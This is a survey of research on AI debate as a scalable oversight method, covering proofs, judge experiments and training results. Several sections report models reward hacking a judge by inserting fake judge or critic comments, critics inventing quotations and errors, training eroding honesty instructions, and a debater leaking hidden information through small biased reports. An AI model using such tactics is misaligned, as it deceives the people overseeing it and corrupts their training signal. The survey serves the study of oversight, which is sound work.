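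An opponent is necessary here because the calculation relies on human judgment. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a *single* untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE. The theorem no longer holds when the calculation may consult a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them, and human judgment is a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) recovers some results with a single prover, but only under extra conditions, such as that the calculation still comes out right when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong.

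*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that writing everything out may be infeasible, because a model may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, while the version they could judge is too long to produce. If the length of the human version grows as the cube of the length of the model's own reasoning, 1,000 steps become a billion. The debaters would then have to go back to splitting claims into sub-claims and exploring only part of the resulting tree, which is where obfuscation arises.

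### Putting a probability on each step

In prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human settles the last one. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong.

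Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate is then off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by making the flaw impossible to find.

The difficulty is that Bob can use small doubts against a true argument as well. If the conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The theorem therefore requires *stability*. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

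$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a small ρ means a sturdy argument. For ten sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 10.

Alice can win with a true argument only if it is stable, but Bob can defeat a false one either way. If the only arguments available are unstable, the judge will reject true claims along with false ones. A system trained this way would be less useful in those domains than it could be, but that is better than misleading the judge.

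The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice. The bound on Bob's computing needs contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for *q* sub-claims, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

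### Sixty-six papers or fifty

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler game for the same kind of question. Alice states her sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can object that a few errors would overturn her conclusion, and Alice loses if her argument is more fragile than the rules allow. Otherwise, the debate continues on a sub-claim that Bob picks at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

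Suppose the question is whether a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees that it is justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would then expose a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If Alice had said that 50 papers meet the standard, a single bad paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a one in fifty chance of finding it.

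Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to arguments of any form, and it turns out to be the same number ρ as in the definition of stability. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight $t_i \geq 0$, such that any set *B* of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every such } B$$

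With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total weight ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Bob picks sub-claim *i*, which has weight $t_i$, with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

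A false sub-claim must rest on something false, so Bob faces the same odds at the next level. His chance of following the lie through all *d* levels is at least $1/\rho^d$, and he needs about $\rho^d$ attempts to expose it. The table assumes that Alice's argument has the same form at each of five levels.

| Alice's argument at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Checks at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
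| 66 of 99 sub-claims hold, and she needs a majority | 17 | about 4 | $4^5$ = 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and she needs a majority | 1 | 50 | $50^5$ = 312.5 million |
| All 99 must hold | 1 | 99 | $99^5$ = 9.5 billion |

In the last row, debate is no better than checking every claim at the bottom of the tree. In the top row, 1,024 checks expose a lie at least 63% of the time, and about three times as many raise this to 95%. If a person did every check, at ten minutes each, 1,024 checks would take about a month of full-time work, and the number in the middle row would take 26,000 years. A trained model could do most of the checking by predicting what the person would say, as the 2023 protocol assumes, so in practice much of the work would be computation.

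Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

### Why nobody can get by with far fewer checks

The October paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose a checker has Bob's honest help and can see the whole tree of claims, but can ask for only *m* judgments. If every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of errors at the bottom reverses the conclusion, and the checker has at most an $m/\rho^d$ chance of checking any of them. To be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not those errors are present, the checker needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ judgments, which is 820 for the top row of the table and 250 million for the middle row.

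The proof treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, so one judgment gives no information about the next. If a checker could read the "code" behind human judgment, techniques like those used to prove IP = PSPACE might need far fewer checks, but the October paper considers this implausible for people. A weaker kind of structure might still help. For example, a person who discovers that one laboratory invented its data would check that laboratory's other papers next, but the black-box model cannot represent this.

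The bound also applies to one way of splitting up a claim. Alice needs only one sturdy argument, even if every other argument for the same conclusion is delicate. In software, for example, she can add overlapping tests so that the case for the program does not depend on any single test.

### Sturdy and delicate conclusions

These results suggest that debate is best at settling questions whose answers rest on a lot of partly independent evidence, so that many pieces would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. One example is whether a drug works, judged from dozens of trials. Debate is worse at settling questions that depend on a long series of fuzzy judgments that must all be right, such as whether a contract is free of loopholes or a complicated plan has no fatal flaw. Ought's film-review arguments were of this second kind, since a claim passed only if every step did.

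An argument can include a few indispensable steps and still need a manageable number of checks. Suppose all 66 papers use the same dataset. Alice then has to add the sub-claim that the dataset is sound, because every paper depends on it. This raises ρ only from about 4 to about 5. With ten such indispensable claims, ρ is about 14, and five levels of this would take about half a million checks. The argument also needs far fewer checks if only one level is delicate. Four levels with ρ = 4 and one with ρ = 50 need about 12,800 checks, provided the rules allow a different limit at each level.

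Long mathematical proofs are delicate but not fuzzy. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate the rest. The hardest cases are then arguments that are both delicate and fuzzy, where debaters can neither add redundant evidence nor turn the steps into mathematics.

It is also not enough for a sturdy argument to exist. The October theorem guarantees Alice a win only if she can find such an argument and answer every sub-claim in it correctly. An expert who recognises a forged painting at a glance may be right and still have no sub-claims to offer in support.

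### Honest answers with a hidden aim

A debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which one debater correctly argues that it is. The debater has plenty of accurate evidence to choose from and favours the items that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which the opponent had no reason to contest.

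They analysed this in the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for chance, where Alice reports a probability at each step. The rules have to allow small errors, so Alice can shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden fact. In their protocol, a shift of less than about 0.04 percentage points hardly affects her chance of winning, but over several million steps the transcript could reveal a substantial part of the hidden fact.

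As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a window of recent steps. With a window of 256 steps, Alice's chance of winning with the largest constant shift that was previously safe falls below 1%, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge must do more work to check a whole window, and the remedy covers only this kind of persistent numerical bias. It would not stop a debater from choosing which true things to say about a bridge. They also measured how much information the transcript carries, not whether it would change a reader's mind.

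### When the judge is wrong

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment. If people consistently approve of a flawed kind of study, it counts as sound under the theorems.

A judge's random mistakes are less serious than systematic ones. If the judge randomly misses the flaws in half of the bad papers, the chance that one check exposes Alice's lie about the 66 papers falls from about one in four to one in eight, and more checks make up for it. But if all 17 bad papers have a statistical flaw that the judge never recognises, no number of checks will expose the lie.

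The same paper analyses a person who makes mistakes while checking the claims of a single AI system. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. The paper's guarantees require a known limit on how often a check lets a false claim through, and nobody knows that limit when the person has a systematic blind spot.

We can also infer little from the theorems about concepts that the judge does not understand. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over a proof in unfamiliar mathematics. The debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still work out that the free functor must be unique. This may work when the steps are formal, but it is much less clear that it works for informal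 concepts, where a judge who does not understand the words cannot tell whether a step follows.

The theorems also do not show that training will find the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but their theorem does not establish whether people are above that threshold.

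## How well judges do in practice, by kind of task

The theorems about debate assume a judge who settles each small dispute correctly. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often judges do this, testing both people and AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate helped a great deal in some experiments and not at all in others, and much of the difference depended on what the judge lacked.

### A text the judge cannot read

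Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens. In the usual set-up, the debaters read the whole text, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates with human debaters and human judges. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

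Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with strong human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with a single human expert. People who can read the full text without a time limit score 89% on the hard questions in QuALITY, so debate closed much of the gap. The judges varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them.

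When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debate and 80% after AI consultancy. This is partly because GPT-4 was much worse than the human experts at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, so a judge who heard from it alone was less likely to be misled. That protection will probably weaken as models get better at arguing.

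Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between AI systems helped both human and AI judges answer reading-comprehension questions. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate, because the judges agreed with the consultant more often whether it was right or wrong.

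However, the arguments may have contributed little to the gain. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds of debate did not help, and judges did better with the debaters' verified quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together. The debaters helped mainly by finding the right passage. That would still be valuable to a judge checking a very long contract, but the result is weak evidence that an opponent can expose the flaw in a false argument.

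### A skill the judge lacks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. In six of them, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being less capable. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four models of different strengths played the judge. Each judge also answered the questions alone.

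| What the judge faced | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden text | Better | Better for three judges, no better for the weakest |
| Mathematics and coding, logic, science and general knowledge | Better | Slightly better for one judge, no clear difference for another, worse for the weakest and the strongest |
| Questions with images | Better | No clear difference |

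The results in the second column are much less favorable to debate than those in the first. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, probably could not make use of the arguments. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so they were no more capable than it was. Even on tasks with hidden texts, every judge did best when it read the text itself.

Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use the information, so a better honest debater would not have fixed most of these errors. The other 12 debates came from a test of common misconceptions, and in half of them the dishonest debater interpreted an ambiguous question to suit its answer.

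Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat when the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The model chose correctly on 71% of the image questions and 84% of the other questions without a hidden text. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. In debate, they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

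A judge's accuracy can stay the same while the balance between the two errors changes, and that balance matters for training. Suppose a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. With made-up rates, a judge who hears only the model might accept 76 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. After a debate, the judge might accept 70 of the right answers and 7 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 79% in both cases, but debate nearly halves the number of wrong answers that earn a reward.

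### A critic who knows better than the judge

Two years later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for what separates the successes from the failures in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge then decides whether the answer is right. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added competition mathematics.

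The table gives each judge's macro-F1 score out of 100, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of the proposed answers are right, a judge that approves everything gets 61% on accuracy but only 38 on macro-F1. The table lists the debaters' model first and the judge second. In the last column, the judge saw the proposed answer without any further argument for or against it.

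| Task | Models | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 91 | 77 | 72 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 77 | 62 | 62 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 83 | 69 | 66 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 74 | 74 | 73 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 69 | 54 | 64 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75 | 68 | 75 |
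| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 58 | 54 | 63 |

On code and logic, debate clearly beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 points. One of those gains, on code, shrank to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Debate helped mostly by getting judges to approve fewer wrong answers, which is the most important improvement for a training signal.

Comparing debate with consultancy makes the mathematics results look better than they are. The gpt-oss judge scored 75 when it saw only the answer and 68 when it also read the proposer's defence. Adding a critic brought the score back to 75, so the critic only undid the harm from the defence. For the weakest pair, debate scored 5 points lower than showing the judge only the answer.

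Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and logic when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's own skill at the task does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a lot from debate, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing.

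In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own check in at least 91% of the debates it decided correctly. In the two failures, adding a critic made the judge check less. The gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% of its correct decisions after consultancy but only 31% after debate, where it summarised the critic's objection as if it were witness testimony. In both failures, the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying answers, so these five pairings cannot show whether the judge's own checking or a more accurate critic matters more.

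The successful judges may also check less carefully than those figures suggest. In the update, the judge in the stronger Qwen pair identified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is because the critic errs on harder questions, but Elasky and Nakasako suspect that judges often just approve whatever the critic says.

One reader objected that this is an elaborate form of grading rather than a debate, because the critic is free to agree. Elasky and Nakasako accept that their game is not adversarial. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Their results are therefore good evidence that a second opinion helps under certain conditions, but show little about what happens when the critic has a reason to mislead.

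### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people who already held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0% and made people with mainstream beliefs more confident in answers that were still wrong.

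In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known topics in science and technology, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

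Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) to 57.6% (53 of 92) with debate. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate result is encouraging because the judges were mostly wrong at first and moved toward the right answer. But guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 answers the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Judges this inaccurate would provide a very noisy training signal.

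The benefit of debate was clearer when judges' votes were combined. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. More confident judgments were also more accurate. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of individual judgments after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

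Among the AI judges, debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4% correct. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges lacked the relevant facts, but most of the larger AI judges already had them and were right 85% to 93% of the time before debate.

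They also instructed some AI judges to hold false beliefs, and debate had mixed effects on these judges. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. The instructions told judges to answer from the false perspective but to revise it if given good reasons, so a judge that kept its view may only have been following the first part. In panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority switched answers more often when the majority was wrong than when it was right. In mixed panels, they switched more often when the majority was right. Copies of one model seem to make as poor a panel here as they did in the checkers puzzle, where extra votes only reinforced a shared mistake.

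Another problem arises when the judge knows the AI's own answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time, and they knew it was right most of the time. They scored about 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

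Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for *both* answers, which resembles a one-turn debate. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones oversight exists to catch. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, so a judge who simply agrees with the model will be harder to beat on average accuracy.

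*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason to worry about a judge who hears only one AI. When people had little confidence in their own answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. True claims were more persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. People were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. An opposing AI could therefore help most when the judge is unsure or confident in a wrong answer.

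### Training a model against a judge

None of these experiments used the judge's verdicts to train a model, which is the use Irving and colleagues proposed for debate. Training tests the judge much harder, because the model makes many thousands of attempts and repeats whatever earned a reward. If the judge has a weakness, the model is likely to find it and earn more reward by exploiting it instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports this failure even when the model's own judgments supply the reward.

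Early attempts to train debaters used the QuALITY questions. A 2023 attempt failed to make judges significantly more accurate, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters in those experiments had to defend answers chosen for them, but training can improve a model's answers only if the model chooses them itself.

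*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model is rewarded according to another model's verdicts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the problems on its own and did not change during training. The model in training, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

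For each problem, the model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, *r*. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

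| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the first row and the last:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is small, but training with a critic also kept the solver's accuracy near its highest level. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the solver's reward kept rising. A developer who has no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so keeping it high matters more than the two-point gain.

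The solver learned crude tricks. It inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems to be flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the judge kept working through the solution step by step, and the solver did not develop the same habits.

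When the solvers were trained on a fifth of the problems, the one trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the one trained on the judge's verdicts earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones. The mathematical skill needed varies from question to question, but a phrase that fools the judge may work on all of them. A model might therefore learn such a trick in a few domains where the judge is weak and use it everywhere.

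### Keeping the critic under control

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think players trained by debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

A limit on the length of critiques works well for errors the critic can describe briefly, such as a wrong sign in line four, but less well for subtle ones. Ought's experts had the same trouble with their 200-character rebuttals of claims about film reviews. Any system trained under such a limit should be better at avoiding errors that are quick to explain than errors that take a page to explain.

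Training overrode the critic's instructions to be honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it hardly ever conceded, because its reward depended on the solver losing. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers told the solver to give *wrong* answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver reached about its usual accuracy. The solver result is only mildly reassuring, since a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

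When the judge was deliberately weakened, so that it could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply then raised accuracy substantially, nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues saw no such benefit with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues saw none from rebuttals in their tests without training. Letting the solver reply seems to matter most when the critic makes false claims that the judge would otherwise believe.

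Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with a rebuttal, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

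The solver still improved with the weak judge, and its accuracy ended up between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly everything, but correct solutions still earn more reward than the average attempt. So a very inaccurate judge can still provide a useful reward, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

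These results come from a single run of each version, and Wells and colleagues had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues suggest another difference between the experiments. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems at the start, so they limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used hard problems, which gave the critic many real errors to find. When nearly every solution is already correct, a critic can usually win only by inventing faults.

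Studies also disagree about how much training the critic needs. Kenton and colleagues found that critics which did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) got most of the benefit from an ordinary critic. They had a model write up to twenty answers to each of ten coding questions and kept the most successful one. When they selected answers by the judge's opinion alone, the selected answers convinced the judge more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's best replies as well brought no significant further gain, but ten questions are too few to settle the disagreement.

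More elaborate protocols may not train well either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in a version of prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol that assigns a probability to each step. The agents settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

### What predicts a gain

The experiments point to missing information, a better critic and a judge who verifies. A simple model shows how these interact. Suppose that the judge alone is right with probability *j* and the critic with probability *c*, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the judge ends up on the right side with probability *v*. The judge's accuracy after hearing the critic is then

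$$jc + v\,[\,j(1-c) + c(1-j)\,]$$

Let the judge be right 70% of the time alone. The accuracy after debate depends on both the critic and how the judge handles disagreements:

| How the judge settles disagreements | Critic right 70% of the time | Critic right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps its own view | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows the critic | 70% | 85% |
| Checks, and picks the right side 80% of the time | 83% | 88% |

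Debate helped so much when the text was hidden from judges because the missing information widened the gap between critic and judge. A judge who has not read the story starts only a little above guessing, so even uncritically following the better-informed side will improve accuracy. If the judge already knows as much as the debaters, accuracy can improve only if the judge checks their arguments.

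In the first column, the critic is no better than the judge, yet checking still raises accuracy to 83%. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes, because when they make the same one, they agree and the judge has no reason to look again. Elasky and colleagues paired each judge with a critic from the same model family, and such pairs probably make many of the same mistakes. A critic from a different developer might help more, though Elasky and Nakasako had not yet tested this.

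The table also assumes that the critic gives its honest opinion. A critic trained to win objects to almost everything, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The judge can benefit only by checking what the objection says. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge could look for the step that the critic claimed was missing. Their weakened judge had the same solution, and the words the critic claimed to quote did not appear in it, but the critic still swayed the judge easily.

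## Forecasts by domain

Debate and task splitting worked in experiments under conditions that hold in only some domains. Those conditions give some idea of where a system built by amplification or debate would surpass human performance early and where it would lag.

Few researchers have published such forecasts. The best known comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) and the discussion below it, Dai worried that AI would speed up technology much more than philosophy. He had also predicted that AI would help first with the activities people understand best in mathematical terms, such as chess and finding proofs, and that moral philosophy would be among the last to benefit.

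### Four questions to ask of a domain

Amplification adds little when a task cannot be divided because every worker has to understand all of it before doing any part. Such a task may contain an obstacle that no number of workers can overcome.

Votes, critics and automatic checkers all depend on errors being easy to find. Software can find a false step in a formal proof within seconds, but a flaw in a ten-year plan may not appear until year eight.

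Distillation may not have enough training signal in some domains. For example, a developer can generate a million programming exercises overnight but can't generate that many peace negotiations with known outcomes.

The last question is whether the judge can correctly answer the small questions left when the splitting or arguing stops. A judge who is usually right can still fail here. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that trained debaters may bring the judge a very unusual selection of questions. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. If a debater can win by confusing the judge, it may learn to steer every debate towards that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time.

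The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of questions. A claim can then win only if its argument holds up no matter which of the judge's answers are overruled within that limit. Dai asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of the judge's answers. Developers could also raise the permitted share until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. This would show only how many errors the system can tolerate, and the judge may make more.

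A favorable answer to one of the four questions can sometimes make up for an unfavorable answer to another. A model with plenty of training signal can learn a task whole even if the task can't be split into parts. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has an intuitive understanding of them that far exceeds any person's. But if the only signal comes from an incompetent judge, more workers and more training will mostly produce work that the judge likes.

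The forecasts in the table below are for a hypothetical system whose average performance across these domains is about human level. The human baseline is a specialist with a working week, ordinary software and reference works, and no AI help. For projects lasting months, the baseline is a small team with six months. The system may spend about as much as the people would cost. "Inference" marks a forecast that no author made but that follows from the evidence about the parts of the methods.

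| Domain | Does the work split? | Are errors cheap to find? | Is the judge competent at the end? | Training signal | Forecast | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long exact procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plenty | Well ahead | Inference |
| Proof-based mathematics | Mostly | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes, if the theorem is familiar | Plenty | Ahead | Dai expected early gains; the rest is inference |
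| Software | Mostly | Where good tests exist | Usually | Plenty | Ahead on well-specified work, about level on deciding what to build | Inference |
| Synthesis of literature | Mostly | Usually | On facts, less so on what they add up to | Moderate | Ahead on coverage, about level on conclusions | Inference |
| Forecasting | Partly | Only after the event | Partly | Plenty for coming months, little for coming decades | Ahead at short range, no better at long range | Inference |
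| New scientific concepts | Poorly | Sometimes, after much work | Often not | Little | Behind | A doubt about relativity, discussed below; the rest is inference |
| Social reasoning | Poorly | Rarely | Partly | Little on private reactions | Behind people who know those involved | Inference, from a hypothetical case of Rohin Shah's |
| Ethics and philosophy | Poorly | Rarely | Disputed | Little | Behind | Dai; Rohin Shah disagreed |
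| Projects lasting months | Partly | Often only late | Partly | Very little | Behind | Inference |
| Persuasion | No need to | Failure shows at once | The judge is the target | Plenty | Ahead | Inference |

### Procedures, proofs and programs

Success on long exact procedures depends on whether there is any step the worker always gets wrong. A small model with voting made a million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi. A specialist who can write a program for the procedure will do just as well, so the system's advantage is in procedures that need some reading at each step, such as applying a 300-page tax code to 50,000 invoices. This forecast could be wrong if every copy of the model misjudges even a few kinds of invoice, as happened with a few moves in the checkers puzzle.

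In mathematics, the proof checker is the deciding factor. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for forty hours a week would take more than two years. But two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that an argument that passes the computer check will very probably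 satisfy him too.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician, Alpöge, started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

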